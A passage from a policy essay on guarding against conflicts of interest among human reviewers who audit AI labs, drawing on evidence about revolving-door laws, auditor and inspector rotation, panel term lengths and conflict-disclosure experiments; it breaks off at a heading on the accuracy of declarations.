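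Whether the future employer gains from strict decisions also matters. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC is not itself the target of enforcement, and it has reason to hire a lawyer who has won large penalties from other firms' clients. A patent law firm, however, wants the examiner to approve its application. A lab that hires its own auditor is in much the same position as the patent firm, because it wants to pass the audit. A reputation for rigour should help a panel member who hopes to join another evaluator or a university.

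The two cases also differ in whether anyone checks the work. Moody's had a separate team that corrected ratings, so a generous analyst risked looking incompetent, whereas few patents are reviewed again. An AI audit based on redacted evidence is closer to the patent case, although seven people who reach a finding together can restrain one another, unlike a lone patent examiner.

For these reasons, the patent results are probably the better guide to how a reviewer who might join the audited lab would behave. They still don't support an exact prediction for AI, because patent examiners make hundreds of fairly standard decisions, while a panel might publish four findings a year.

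### One-year rules for company auditors and bank examiners

Several US laws restrict moves from overseeing an organisation to working for it, or contact with an old agency after the move.

| Rule | Whom it restricts | What it forbids | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 206 | The accounting firm | Auditing a company whose chief executive or a top finance officer worked on its audit while at the firm | One year before the audit begins |
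| Senior bank examiner rule | The examiner | Any paid work for the bank they examined, including consulting | One year after leaving the agency |
| Federal rule for senior officials | The former official | Contacting their old agency on official business for someone else | One year |
| Federal rule on matters under an official's responsibility | The former official | Contacting the government for someone else on matters pending under them in their last year | Two years |
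| Federal rule on matters an official handled personally | The former official | Contacting the government for someone else on those matters | Permanent |

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under Section 206, an accounting firm loses a client's audit if one of its auditors takes a listed senior post at that client too soon. The auditor can still take the job, but the rule gives the firm a reason to watch its own staff. It doesn't cover junior posts.

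Copying section 206 for AI could backfire. If Lab A wanted to get rid of a strict evaluator, it could hire one of the evaluator's staff into a senior post, which would disqualify the evaluator for a year. A large company can turn to another big accounting firm, but there are only a handful of specialist AI evaluators. Restricting the lab's hiring would be safer than disqualifying the evaluator.

The cooling-off rule for bank examiners is a better model for a panel of individuals. Congress enacted it in 2004, after an examiner who had overseen Riggs Bank took a job there. It applies to people who served as a bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last 12 months at the agency. It also covers consulting, so an examiner can't avoid it by becoming a contractor. Violators can be fined up to $250,000 and banned from banking for up to five years.

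Rules that restrict former officials from contacting their old agency limit what they can do for a new employer, but don't remove the temptation to please a future employer while still in government. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* gives the example of Robert Khuzami, who left his job as the SEC's head of enforcement to join the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. For a year he couldn't appear before the SEC for the firm's clients, but he could advise colleagues behind the scenes.

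A rule like this would stop a former member of an AI panel from representing a lab before the panel, but it would not stop a current member from softening a finding to get a job at that lab.

### Evidence from before and after such rules

US states adopted revolving-door laws in different years, so researchers can compare states that had just adopted one with states that hadn't. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) makes this comparison using electricity prices from 1960 to 1996. Public utility commissioners set those prices, so if the hope of a job at a utility led them to set higher prices, restricting those jobs should have lowered prices.

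Law and Long found that the laws had no significant effect on prices when averaged over all the years after adoption. When they estimated each year separately, industrial prices were 5% to 9% lower in the first four years and not significantly different after that. Residential and commercial prices did not change significantly in any year.

Even the temporary fall is smaller than it looks. Law and Long's estimates for the five years before adoption were already 3% to 4% below the comparison level, although those gaps weren't statistically significant. The fall in industrial prices was only about one to five percentage points when measured against the year just before the law.

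Law and Long suggest that utilities eventually had to pass on their rising costs, or found other ways to influence commissioners. In either case, the law could still have reduced favouritism for a while. Electricity prices are also an imprecise measure of favouritism, because fuel costs affect them far more directly than commissioners' career plans do.

The laws had clearer effects on careers. Law and Long traced 97 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. Those whose state barred them from later working on their old cases had served 3.2 fewer years and were 40 percentage points less likely to take a private-sector job. An earlier study, *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011), found that commissioners in states with such laws also had less expertise. These comparisons are less reliable than the one on prices, because states with and without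 the laws may have attracted different people regardless of the laws.

Law and Long also describe a study by Gely and Zardkoohi on companies with ties to members of the US cabinet. Under Presidents Carter, Reagan and George H. W. Bush, the companies' shares did unusually well when their contacts joined the government. Returns were lower under President Clinton, who tightened the limits on what officials could do after leaving government. Investors apparently expected the new limits to make connections less valuable, though the change of president could have affected their expectations for other reasons.

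There is also evidence that people avoid the rules. In 2007 Congress barred staff who earned at least 75% of a member's salary from lobbying their former employers for a year after they left. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street*, which used records of all congressional staff from 2001 to 2016, found that after the change people clustered just below that salary level. A summary, *Postemployment Ban Prompts Staff To Sort Into Lower-Paid Jobs*, adds that those who stayed below it were more likely to become lobbyists and earned more when they started.

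Some federal officials also accept lower pay to avoid a cooling-off period. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) examined federal payroll records from 2004 to 2021. The one-year cooling-off period for senior officials applies above a certain salary, and in 13 agencies an unusual number of people earned just less than that. The paper estimates that 32% of the regulators in those agencies gave up about $7,000 a year, or 5% of the average salary, to avoid the restriction, and some turned down promotions.

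This is strong evidence that officials care about their future jobs and that even a mild restriction burdens them. The evidence that these officials were lenient is weaker. The 13 agencies issued fewer and less costly rules than other agencies, but they also differed from them in many other ways, and a less costly rule isn't necessarily a worse one.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues then built a model of the choices officials face and fitted it to the payroll data. In the model, doubling the ban to two years reduces leniency by only 2.7%, while removing it increases leniency by about 3%. According to Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, the longer ban would shrink the supply of recruits by about 0.14%. These are predictions, and they concern a ban on contacting an agency rather than on taking a job. The effect on recruitment may also be larger for a panel that draws on a few hundred people,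 many of whom could earn far more at a lab.

The case for bans on taking jobs therefore relies mostly on inference from the evidence about temptation. That inference is sound but limited. Delaying a reward makes it worth less in the leniency condition, but the before-and-after studies show much more clearly that restrictions change people's careers than that they change their decisions.

### How long should the wait be?

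The right length depends on what the wait is supposed to weaken, because shares, loyalty and knowledge fade at different rates.

**Shares** don't fade at all, so the recusal window should start when the member sells them, not when they leave the lab.

Judging by the SEC study, loyalty to a former employer lasts more than a year, and possibly much longer. The study can't establish an exact duration, but it makes a cooling-off period of two or three years easier to defend than one of 12 months. Three years would match the European Medicines Agency's rule.

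Someone who leaves a panel for Lab A takes **inside knowledge** of how the panel works and may also know the secrets of Labs B, C and D. Similarly, staff who left the US audit regulator for KPMG knew which audits the regulator planned to inspect. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, found that companies became more likely to win government contracts after appointing a former regulator who had left the agency within the previous two years. They think this is because of what the former regulators know. The result suggests that such knowledge can stay valuable for much of two years.

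Technical knowledge in AI probably becomes outdated faster than that. The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic suggests that details of training methods could be outdated within months. Knowledge of people and habits, such as which manager resists bad news, should stay useful for longer.

A panel loses less from a long recusal window than it first appears. A former employee of Lab A is most useful in the first year, when they could still answer the panel's written questions while recused from judging the lab. By the third year, the panel loses little by keeping them out of the audit.

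Under a post-service restriction, a reviewer's skills go out of date while they wait to join a lab they audited. A year away from frontier systems could damage a researcher's career more than a year's wait would damage an accountant's. But the reviewer could spend that year working at a university, another evaluator or a lab they hadn't audited.

Kempf and Lourie both found that analysts were biased towards their future employer in their final year. If favouritism appears mostly when a move is close, a one-year gap between a reviewer's last audit of a lab and their first day there might prevent much of it. The gap should run from the last audit, not from the end of the reviewer's service, or it will penalise people who audited the lab long ago. But the analysts could move as soon as they got an offer, whereas reviewers who knew they had to wait a year might start trying to please the lab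 earlier.

A ban on job talks during the audit would address the most immediate temptation. US federal law already bars officials from working on matters that affect an employer they are negotiating a job with. A similar rule would have covered the METR evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic while assessing it. Such a rule also restricts the reviewer much less than a ban on taking the job.

### Can a small panel use a narrow ban?

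Kempf prefers banning analysts from joining organisations they have recently rated to banning them from joining the whole industry. The narrower ban removes the most dangerous job offer and keeps the incentive to build a good reputation with everyone else. It seems right for a rating agency, where each analyst covers only some banks.

A ban on joining any lab a member has audited works less well on a panel that audits every leading lab. If the seven-member panel audits all four labs each year with five members on each audit, it has 20 places to fill, so the average member takes part in almost three audits. The ban would then leave most members with one lab they could join, or none. The panel could instead apply the ban only to the members who led each audit or drafted its findings.

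The salary thresholds show the risk of restricting only people with the title of lead auditor. Someone who wants a lab job will decline the title and do the same work as a "technical adviser". The rule should depend on what people did, such as grading a problem or writing a conclusion, which the panel could record at the time.

A narrow ban also needs to define a job broadly enough to include consulting, board seats, paid talks, and work for the lab's parent company or subsidiaries. Otherwise a lab could pay a former reviewer as a consultant during a 12-month ban and hire them when it ends. A promise of a future job should count too, because a reviewer who has one only needs to wait out the ban.

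### Enforcing the wait and paying for it

Many labs and evaluators are in California, where the law voids most contracts that stop someone from working in their profession. If an evaluator there wrote a one-year ban into its staff contracts, a court might well refuse to enforce it. A court is more likely to enforce a restriction in a statute, because legislators can make an exception to the general rule.

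Restricting the lab might be easier than restricting the reviewer, and OpenAI's "cool off periods" may do this. But agreements between employers not to hire each other's staff can break competition law, so a lab's promise not to hire its reviewers would need to be no broader than the audit requires. A public authority could avoid some of this difficulty by including a consequence for such hiring in the terms of the audit. For example, if Lab A hired a reviewer within the year, it would have to pay for a second team to redo that reviewer's part of the audit.

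Someone also has to pay for the wait. If a reviewer could earn $600,000 a year at Lab A but only $350,000 at the best employer still open to them, a one-year restriction costs them $250,000. If the authority pays nothing, people who expect such offers may refuse to serve, and they may be the most capable candidates. Financial firms often pay departing staff to stay out of the market for a while, an arrangement known as garden leave.

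Paying reviewers only when they turn down a real job offer would be cheaper than paying everyone, but a lab could help a friendly reviewer collect the money by making an offer it didn't mean. A higher fee for all members avoids that. The $7,000 a year that federal officials gave up is a rough lower bound for that fee. They were avoiding only a one-year limit on whom they could contact, and a one-year ban on taking the job would cost AI reviewers far more.

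## Do fixed terms and rotation make auditors stricter?

Even a reviewer who has never worked for a lab and never wants to can become too comfortable with it after auditing it for years. Fixed terms and rotation limit how long a reviewer can audit the same lab, but the panel loses what that reviewer has learned. A reviewer on their fourth audit of Lab A knows which records tend to have gaps and which managers give straight answers. But they may also have stopped asking about a weakness they accepted in the first audit, partly because raising it now would mean admitting they let it pass. A newcomer has no earlier decision to defend but may not know the weakness exists.

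In financial auditing, rotation can replace the lead auditor but keep the audit firm, with its methods and files, or it can replace the whole firm. A term limit on a panel member is closer to replacing the lead auditor, because the panel and its records stay. But a member whose term ends stops auditing every lab, while an accountant who rotates off one client takes their experience to another.

The evidence that newcomers are stricter is clearest for inspectors. For company auditors, rotation has shown modest benefits or none, and replacing the whole firm may make audits worse for a few years.

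### Rotation rules for company auditors

US accounting firms have had to rotate the partner in charge of an audit since the 1970s. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, describe how the rules tightened after Enron collapsed. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a lead partner could serve a client for seven years and return after two years away. Section 203 of the Act and the SEC's rules under it cut the term to five years and lengthened the break to five. The same limits apply to the review partner, a second accountant at the firm who checks the lead partner's work. Many large firms told the SEC they supported the goal but wanted shorter breaks.

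The European Union requires companies to change both the audit firm and the lead partner, while US regulators decided against mandatory firm rotation (Pettinicchio 2020, *Empirical evidence*). Under EU Regulation 537/2014, the lead partner must normally leave after seven years and the firm after ten. Member states can let a firm stay for up to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or 24 if it appoints a second firm to audit jointly.

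### Changing the partner in China and the United States

An audit adjustment is a correction that an auditor gets a company to make before it publishes its accounts. Outsiders rarely see these corrections, so most researchers judge auditors by the published accounts, which also depend on how honest the company was. Lennox, Wu and Zhang, in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, obtained data on adjustments in China and concluded that mandatory rotation improved audits in the years immediately before and after the change of partner.

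Supporters of rotation also expect a "peer review effect", because a partner who knows a colleague will soon go through the files has a reason to leave them in good order. This effect could explain an improvement that begins before the newcomer arrives, which the newcomer's fresh view can't. A panel could get some of the benefit of this effect without losing anyone by having a second member redo part of the previous year's audit.

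Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, also found that audits in China improved in the three years after a mandatory partner rotation. They studied 273 listed companies from 2004 to 2011. The improvement was greatest in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing audit firms. They found no improvement where legal institutions were more developed.

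Gipper and colleagues used confidential data from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Their sample covered 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014 and included 3,852 changes of lead partner, 62% of which happened because the partner had reached the five-year limit. They measured audit quality in many ways, including how often companies had to correct past accounts and how often the regulator's inspectors found fault with an audit.

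On average, audit quality did not fall over a partner's five-year term or rise when a new partner took over. The sample was large enough to detect quite small changes. The one exception was that companies announced corrections to past accounts more often in the two years after a change of partner, as you would expect if new partners sometimes found old mistakes. Gipper and colleagues' published version, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, has the same main result.

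Every partner in the study was subject to the five-year limit, so this finding doesn't show that the limit is useless. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a decline, or that other pressures, such as inspections and lawsuits, may keep US auditors careful anyway. Two of the three researchers had positions at the regulator, which checked the paper for confidential information but didn't review its results.

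New partners seem to make up for what they don't know by working longer. Audit hours rose in the first year after a change of partner and then declined, while fees fell at first and then rose. At large, complex clients, the new partner often shadowed the old one before taking over, so the extra hours came in the old partner's last year.

Gipper and colleagues also found that clients were more likely to have to correct their accounts in the year before a partner left ahead of the five-year limit. Where the partner had no obvious reason to leave, such as retirement or promotion, the regulator's inspectors had also found more faults. Firms apparently replace some partners because their work is poor. An AI panel with fixed terms would need a similar way to remove weak members early, or they could stay until their terms ended.

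No regulator yet inspects AI evaluators' work, and in that respect AI auditing is more like the Chinese provinces where rotation helped than like US accounting. But rotation in China helped most where many audit firms competed, and AI auditing has only a handful of specialist evaluators. The comparison therefore gives some reason to expect rotation to help AI audits, but not a strong one.

A break doesn't always undo familiarity. China lets audit partners return to a client after two years away. According to *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?*, partners who returned tended to treat their former clients more favourably. The old partner was also more likely to return if the client had faced large audit adjustments just before the break ended. A lab that found a replacement reviewer too strict might likewise ask for the old one, so the authority shouldn't let labs influence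 who returns.

### Changing the firm in Italy

Italy made listed companies change their audit firm long before the rest of the EU did. Until 2006, a company appointed a firm for three years and could renew the appointment twice, so it had to choose another firm after nine years.

Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that mandatory changes of audit firm in Italy were expensive. In its first year, a new firm worked 17% more hours than normal for a fee 16% lower, or about 28% less per hour, but it more than recovered the discount in later years. Outgoing firms charged 7% more than normal in their last year but didn't cut back on work. The quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later, and the researchers concluded that Italy's experience did not support mandatory rotation.

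Gipper and colleagues found a similar drawback in the United States, using 431 cases in which companies chose to change audit firms. In its first year, a new firm was more likely to report serious weaknesses in the client's internal controls. The regulator was also more likely to find fault with the new firm's audit. So new firms apparently criticised more readily and made more mistakes, although companies that change auditors may already have unusual problems.

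A second Italian study suggests another reason for weak audits in the early years. In *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) expected audit firms to be strictest in their third and last term, when they could no longer hope for reappointment and would worry about what their successors might find. In a 2011 paper, the US audit regulator illustrated this last point with the claim that Arthur Andersen would have had a very different relationship with Enron in 1996 if it had known that a competitor would take over in 1997.

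Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta tested the idea on 171 Italian companies from 1985 to 2004. A company can overstate its profits by reporting too much working capital, for example by counting on money that customers may never pay. The researchers estimated how much working capital each company needed for its level of sales and subtracted this from what it reported. The difference was lower in an auditor's third term than in the first by 1.2% of sales, which they took as a sign of stricter auditing.

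Both studies found that audits were weakest at the start, but they point to different remedies. If new firms do worse because they don't know the client, longer terms would help, but if they do worse because they want to keep the client, the remedy is a term the client can't renew. The Italian data can't fully separate the two causes, since a firm's last term was also the one in which it knew the client best.

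The first and second terms did not differ significantly in the simplest comparison, which favours the reappointment explanation, because a firm that was steadily learning should have improved between them. But 58% of the partner suspensions that the Italian regulator imposed between 1992 and 2004 were for audits in a firm's first three years, which made up only 39% of the observations in the researchers' sample. That looks more like inexperience, since a firm that wants reappointment has no reason to do work that gets its partners suspended. Both causes probably contributed.

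In 2006 Italy replaced the three renewable terms with a single nine-year appointment. This removed the company's regular chance to drop a strict auditor but gave the auditor just as much time to learn about the company.

### Inspectors who return to the same site

Restaurant inspections offer a simpler test, because different inspectors visit the same kitchen within a short time and count violations on the same form. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied inspections in Florida. After allowing for some inspectors being stricter than others everywhere, they found that a new inspector reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. Jin and Lee think this is probably because inspectors pay more attention on a first visit. In their 2014 version, which used data from 2003 to 2010, the gap was larger when the previous inspector had visited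 the restaurant more often.

Inspectors who miss problems through inattention are less to blame than those who overlook them out of friendship, but the problems still go unreported. Screening for conflicts of interest wouldn't help with inattention, because a bored inspector has no conflict to declare.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, found a smaller effect among auditors who check working conditions in factories for international brands. It used 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one auditing company, from 2004 to 2009. When at least one member of the team had audited the factory before, the team reported 4% fewer violations, about 6.2 instead of 6.5. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so returning auditors are unlikely to have simply been given better factories.

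One possible innocent explanation is that a factory fixes whatever its last auditor complained about. An auditor who returns and looks for the same things will then find less, while a new auditor with other interests will find other problems. Short and colleagues controlled for the number of earlier audits, but that wouldn't fully remove this effect. The effect would still be a reason to change auditors, since the factory's other problems would otherwise stay hidden.

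The factory effect may be smaller than the restaurant effect because most of the factory audits had at least two auditors. A newcomer on the team could notice what a returning colleague overlooked.

Short and colleagues also measured how long auditors had been in the job, which is different from how well they knew a particular factory. More experienced teams reported more violations, although each extra year added less than the one before. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the auditing company reported about a fifth more violations than a team whose longest-serving member had one. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses also reported about one more violation per audit than a team whose best-trained member had taken two.

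The most useful result for an AI panel in the research on rotation is probably that experience of auditing made people stricter, while knowing the site made them slightly more lenient. A panel would therefore do better to move experienced reviewers between labs than to replace them with beginners.

A longer list of violations isn't always better, though. Short and colleagues cite earlier research by Bardach and Kagan, who thought that new inspectors report every violation because they lack the confidence to judge which ones are dangerous. A new AI reviewer might similarly report a dozen gaps in a lab's records without recognizing that one of them is critical.

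### Ten years for nuclear inspectors

Resident inspectors at US nuclear sites are the closest existing equivalent to embedded evaluators with long assignments. They work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) but spend their days at the site they oversee and live nearby. The NRC (1997) considered how to balance their objectivity against continuity of expertise when the average inspector had become less experienced and more were leaving each year. Under its 2005 inspection manual, an inspector could spend at most seven years at one site.

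In September 2025 the NRC raised the limit to ten years, citing "continued difficulty in staffing" the posts (*Staff Requirements*, 2025). *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (2025) explains that the old limit forced inspectors to relocate at least every seven years, which made it hard to fill the posts and keep people in them. Seven of the inspectors' offices were less than 90% staffed in 2025, although the NRC described this as an improvement on earlier years.

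So the NRC's reason for lengthening the limit was not a finding that inspectors stay objective for ten years. It asked its staff to assess how the change affects recruitment and retention, but not how it affects what inspectors report. Unless someone compares inspectors' findings in their eighth, ninth and tenth years with earlier ones, no one will know whether the longer limit makes inspectors less objective.

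The NRC has other safeguards against familiarity. Its manual *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism" towards the company. Managers should watch each inspector at work at least once a year, and must record the inspector's objectivity in the inspector's annual performance review. Resident inspectors must spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. For nuclear fuel facilities, the NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) adds that inspectors should not normally return to the same facility, even after an assignment elsewhere, and that an incoming inspector should typically overlap with the outgoing one for about three months.

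An AI panel could fairly easily copy the NRC's practices of sending inspectors to another plant for a week each year and having outgoing and incoming inspectors overlap. The ten-year limit is a poor guide, because the NRC set it to spare inspectors from moving house. Nuclear plants are scattered across the country, but most of the leading US labs are in the San Francisco Bay Area, so a reviewer could switch labs without changing their commute much.

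### Turnover on a seven-member panel

Suppose the seven panel members in the earlier example serve non-renewable three-year terms. If the terms are staggered, three members leave one year and two leave in each of the next two years. The table gives experience in member-years, so three people who have each served two years have six member-years between them.

| Start of year | Members replaced | Experience before the change | Experience lost | Experience remaining |
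|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 3 | 15 member-years | 9 (60%) | 6 member-years |
| Year 2 | 2 | 13 member-years | 6 (46%) | 7 member-years |
| Year 3 | 2 | 14 member-years | 6 (43%) | 8 member-years |

The cycle then repeats. With simultaneous terms, all seven members would leave together every third year, taking 21 member-years of experience with them. The new panel would start with none, then have seven member-years after one year and 14 after two. That averages seven, the same as with staggered terms. Staggering therefore doesn't raise the panel's average experience, but it avoids a year when every member is new to the job.

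Staggered terms can also preserve lenient habits after everyone who started them has left, because new members learn from old ones what counts as normal. Replacing the whole panel at once would break such habits, but the panel would lose its experience of where to look, which seems too great a loss when its work depends on that experience. A less disruptive remedy is to have new members grade a few problems from a past audit before they see the panel's grades, and then discuss the differences.

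The amount of experience the panel loses depends mainly on term length. With evenly staggered terms of *T* years, the panel loses an average of 2/(*T* + 1) of its experience each year, and its members have served an average of (*T* − 1)/2 years just after each change.

| Length of a single term | New members needed per decade | Average service just after a change | Experience lost each year |
|---|---|---|---|
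| 2 years | 35 | 0.5 years | 67% |
| 3 years | 23 | 1 year | 50% |
| 5 years | 14 | 2 years | 33% |
| 6 years | 12 | 2.5 years | 29% |
| 9 years | 8 | 4 years | 20% |

In such a small field, finding 23 suitable members in a decade would be much harder than finding 12. Short terms would also make each vacancy harder to fill, because members who leave can't return for some time and the best candidates may already have served.

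High turnover also makes recusal harder. In the year when three members are new, only four have any experience. If two of those four have a conflict with Lab A, three of the five people left to audit it are beginners.

Longer terms also make it harder for a government to change the panel's outlook by replacing its members. With three-year terms, a new government could appoint a majority of the seven members within two annual rounds. With six-year terms, it would need three or four rounds.

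Everyone on a new panel joins on the same day, so the authority could stagger their terms by giving the first seven members terms of different lengths and moving to a standard length afterwards. It should draw lots to decide who gets the short terms, so that it can't give them to the people it expects to be difficult.

### Who decides on a second term?

Members who can be reappointed have a reason to please whoever makes the reappointment decision. The Italian companies chose their own auditors, so the auditors had a reason to please the companies they audited. Members of an AI panel would have the same incentive if labs could approve or veto their second terms, or even if the authority routinely asked labs for their opinion on reappointments.

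Leaving reappointment to a public authority is better, but a government might prefer a mild panel if it wants to attract AI investment, or a harsh one if it has just been through an AI scandal. If the other panel members decide, someone who often disagrees with them may not get a second term. The scientific panel that advises the EU's AI Office has two-year terms that the Commission can renew without limit, so its members can face pressure over reappointment every two years.

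A single six-year term and a three-year term renewable once have the same maximum length, and they produce the same turnover if every member gets a second term. The renewable version gives the authority an easy way to drop someone who does the job poorly. But it also lets the authority drop someone for an accurate but unwelcome finding, and outsiders couldn't tell which had happened. A single long term with a short published list of grounds for removal, such as missed meetings or a hidden conflict, would let the authority remove most poor members with less risk of this.

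A single term removes the hope of reappointment, but it probably won't make individual members as strict throughout as the Italian firms were at the end. An Italian firm in its last term was about to lose one client and would keep all the others. A panel member in their last year may be about to lose their main source of income, and a lab they have just audited may be the obvious place to look for a job. Research on analysts who moved to companies they had rated found the most favouritism in that last year. The end of a term should therefore encourage strictness in evaluator organisations, but it could do the opposite for individual members.

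The authority could bar members from grading in their final year and have them train their successors instead. With three-year terms, the panel would fall short of its quorum of five in the year when three members are about to leave, because only four could grade. With six-year terms, one or two members would step back each year, leaving five or six. A ban on job talks during an audit would be easier to combine with short terms.

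Panel members who have a secure job to return to, such as professors on leave, have less reason to seek work at the labs.

### Changing which lab a member leads on

The factory evidence suggests rotating reviewers between labs within a single term. A new member could spend the first year shadowing the lead reviewer for Lab A, take over as lead for a year or two, and then lead on Lab B for the rest of the term. Lab A would get a new lead every year or two without the panel losing a member.

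Seven members are just about enough for this. In the year when three members are new, the other four can each lead on one of the four labs, provided none of them has a conflict with the lab they get. If one of those four were ill for a long time, another would have to lead on two labs, or a new member would have to lead on one. The arrangement also only partly prevents familiarity if all seven members still discuss every lab each year.

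Evaluator organisations could also rotate their own staff. METR, which reviewed Anthropic several times in 2026, could send some different people each time, although it might not have two people for every specialty.

Forcing labs to change the evaluator organisation makes less sense for now. The EU's ten-year limit would have no effect, because none of the specialist evaluators has existed for that long. A limit of two or three years would remove an evaluator at about the time it had learned how the lab works. A lab that disliked a strict evaluator would also know when that evaluator had to leave and, under a law like Illinois's, could choose the replacement. If the Italian figures hold for AI evaluators, small ones would do extra work for each new lab for less money, with no long contract in which to recover the cost.

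### How quickly does knowledge of a lab go out of date?

All of this evidence comes from fields that change more slowly than AI. A restaurant kitchen has similar hazards from year to year, and an audit partner who learns how a company records its sales can use that knowledge for years. Much of what a reviewer learns about a lab's training methods or monitoring tools may be obsolete by the next annual audit. A panel that replaced a reviewer would then lose less technical knowledge than an audit firm that replaced an accountant, which weakens the argument for very long terms.

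Rapid change might also keep returning reviewers alert. If inspectors lose interest because they keep seeing the same kitchen, a reviewer who sees a new model and a new monitoring system every year may stay attentive more easily. Nobody seems to have tested this. Rapid change wouldn't prevent reviewers from becoming familiar with the lab's staff, since the head of safety may stay while everything else changes.

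People take more care when someone else will soon review their work. This result should carry over best to panels that audit AI labs, because it doesn't depend on how fast the field moves and needs only a successor who can see the old files. An accounting firm keeps those files routinely, but a panel of seven individuals would have to arrange to keep them. The Illinois law also lets a lab restrict the notes an auditor takes away, so a successor at Lab A might inherit little more than a finished report.

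US accounting firms put in extra hours after a change of partner, and this may be the hardest part of rotation to copy. An accounting firm can decide to spend longer on a client, but the lab usually decides how long AI reviewers get. METR and Redwood Research had only six days for their investigation at OpenAI. If a new team needed two of those days to get to know the lab, it would have only four left to investigate. An authority that rotates reviewers should secure longer access for a new lead's first audit, or let the new lead start learning about the lab before the old one leaves.

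## What can disclosure registers and access logs reveal or prevent?

A new reviewer can catch a predecessor's mistakes only if someone kept a record of the work, such as an access log of what panel members did during the audit. A panel can also keep a register of interests, which lists the shares, past jobs, funders and other ties members have when an audit starts.

Disclosure costs little and excludes nobody, but the best-known experiment on it had a discouraging result.

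### The coin-jar experiment

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether people give better advice when they have to disclose a conflict of interest. Cain's doctoral thesis of the same name contains the full figures.

The 147 participants were undergraduates, each assigned to be an adviser or an estimator. In each of six rounds, the advisers examined a jar of coins closely, knowing that it held between $10 and $30. The estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Each estimator read one adviser's suggestion and then guessed the jar's value. More accurate guesses earned more money.

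The researchers paid some advisers more when the estimator was accurate. They paid others more when the estimator guessed too high, and the estimator didn't know this. A third group was also paid more for high guesses, but the estimator learned this from a note in large bold type under the suggestion. All the advisers also gave the researchers a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate.

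| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, secretly | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

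Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators trusted the disclosed advice less, but they adjusted too little: they discounted it by about $4 more than estimators whose advisers were paid for accuracy, while the advice was almost $8 higher. Estimators also earned less, and advisers more, when the conflict was disclosed than when it was secret, although both of these differences in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

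Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. The advisers may have expected the estimator to discount their figure and raised it to compensate. They may also have felt that a warning made it fair to mislead, which the researchers call moral licensing.

The experiment had a flaw. Participants tended to underestimate the amount in the jars, which averaged $18.16, so inflated advice often made their guesses more accurate. Under disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but the errors were still larger, apparently because individual guesses varied so much.

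A second experiment in the thesis avoided this problem by asking 261 people about the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each adviser stayed with the same estimator and had to handwrite the disclosure. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested $236,137 when the conflict was secret and $255,394 when they had disclosed it. Estimators discounted the disclosed advice, but again not enough.

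People find it hard to ignore a number even when they know someone chose it to mislead them. Cain also describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The warnings had no significant effect on their answers.

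Readers of an AI audit are in a worse position than the estimators in these experiments, who at least saw the jar. Someone who learns that one of five reviewers owns shares in Lab B can't tell how much harsher the report would have been without that reviewer. The other panel members have seen the evidence and can correct for a colleague's bias, but the experiments suggest they will correct too little. So when a member declares shares in a lab, the authority still needs to decide whether to recuse the member or ask them to sell the shares.

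### Ties that people can avoid

Unlike the advisers in these experiments, real reviewers can often refuse a payment that would give them a conflict. Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* that both mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead advisers to avoid conflicts of interest. A panel member who knows that a consulting fee from Lab B will appear beside their name may turn it down.

This benefit applies only to ties that members can still choose to avoid or give up. The member who left Lab A a year ago can't undo the job, and a member is unlikely to end a marriage to avoid disclosing it. Cain also warns that people may go to some trouble to avoid meeting the technical conditions that trigger disclosure. For instance, if a register covers only shares in a member's own name, the member can give them to a relative.

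Laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public have had mixed results. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), a review of such evidence, a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. Prescriptions of both generic and branded drugs fell, which is odd because companies have little reason to pay doctors to prescribe generics. Doctors may have become more cautious in general.

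One study in the review found that a federal law had little effect on average payments but led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors. Another found that in states that required public disclosure, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 but rose for those who had accepted more. If reviewers behave the same way, a register might end small gifts such as free lunches but not large consulting contracts. A panel therefore needs a limit on large interests as well as a register.

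### Are the declarations accurate?

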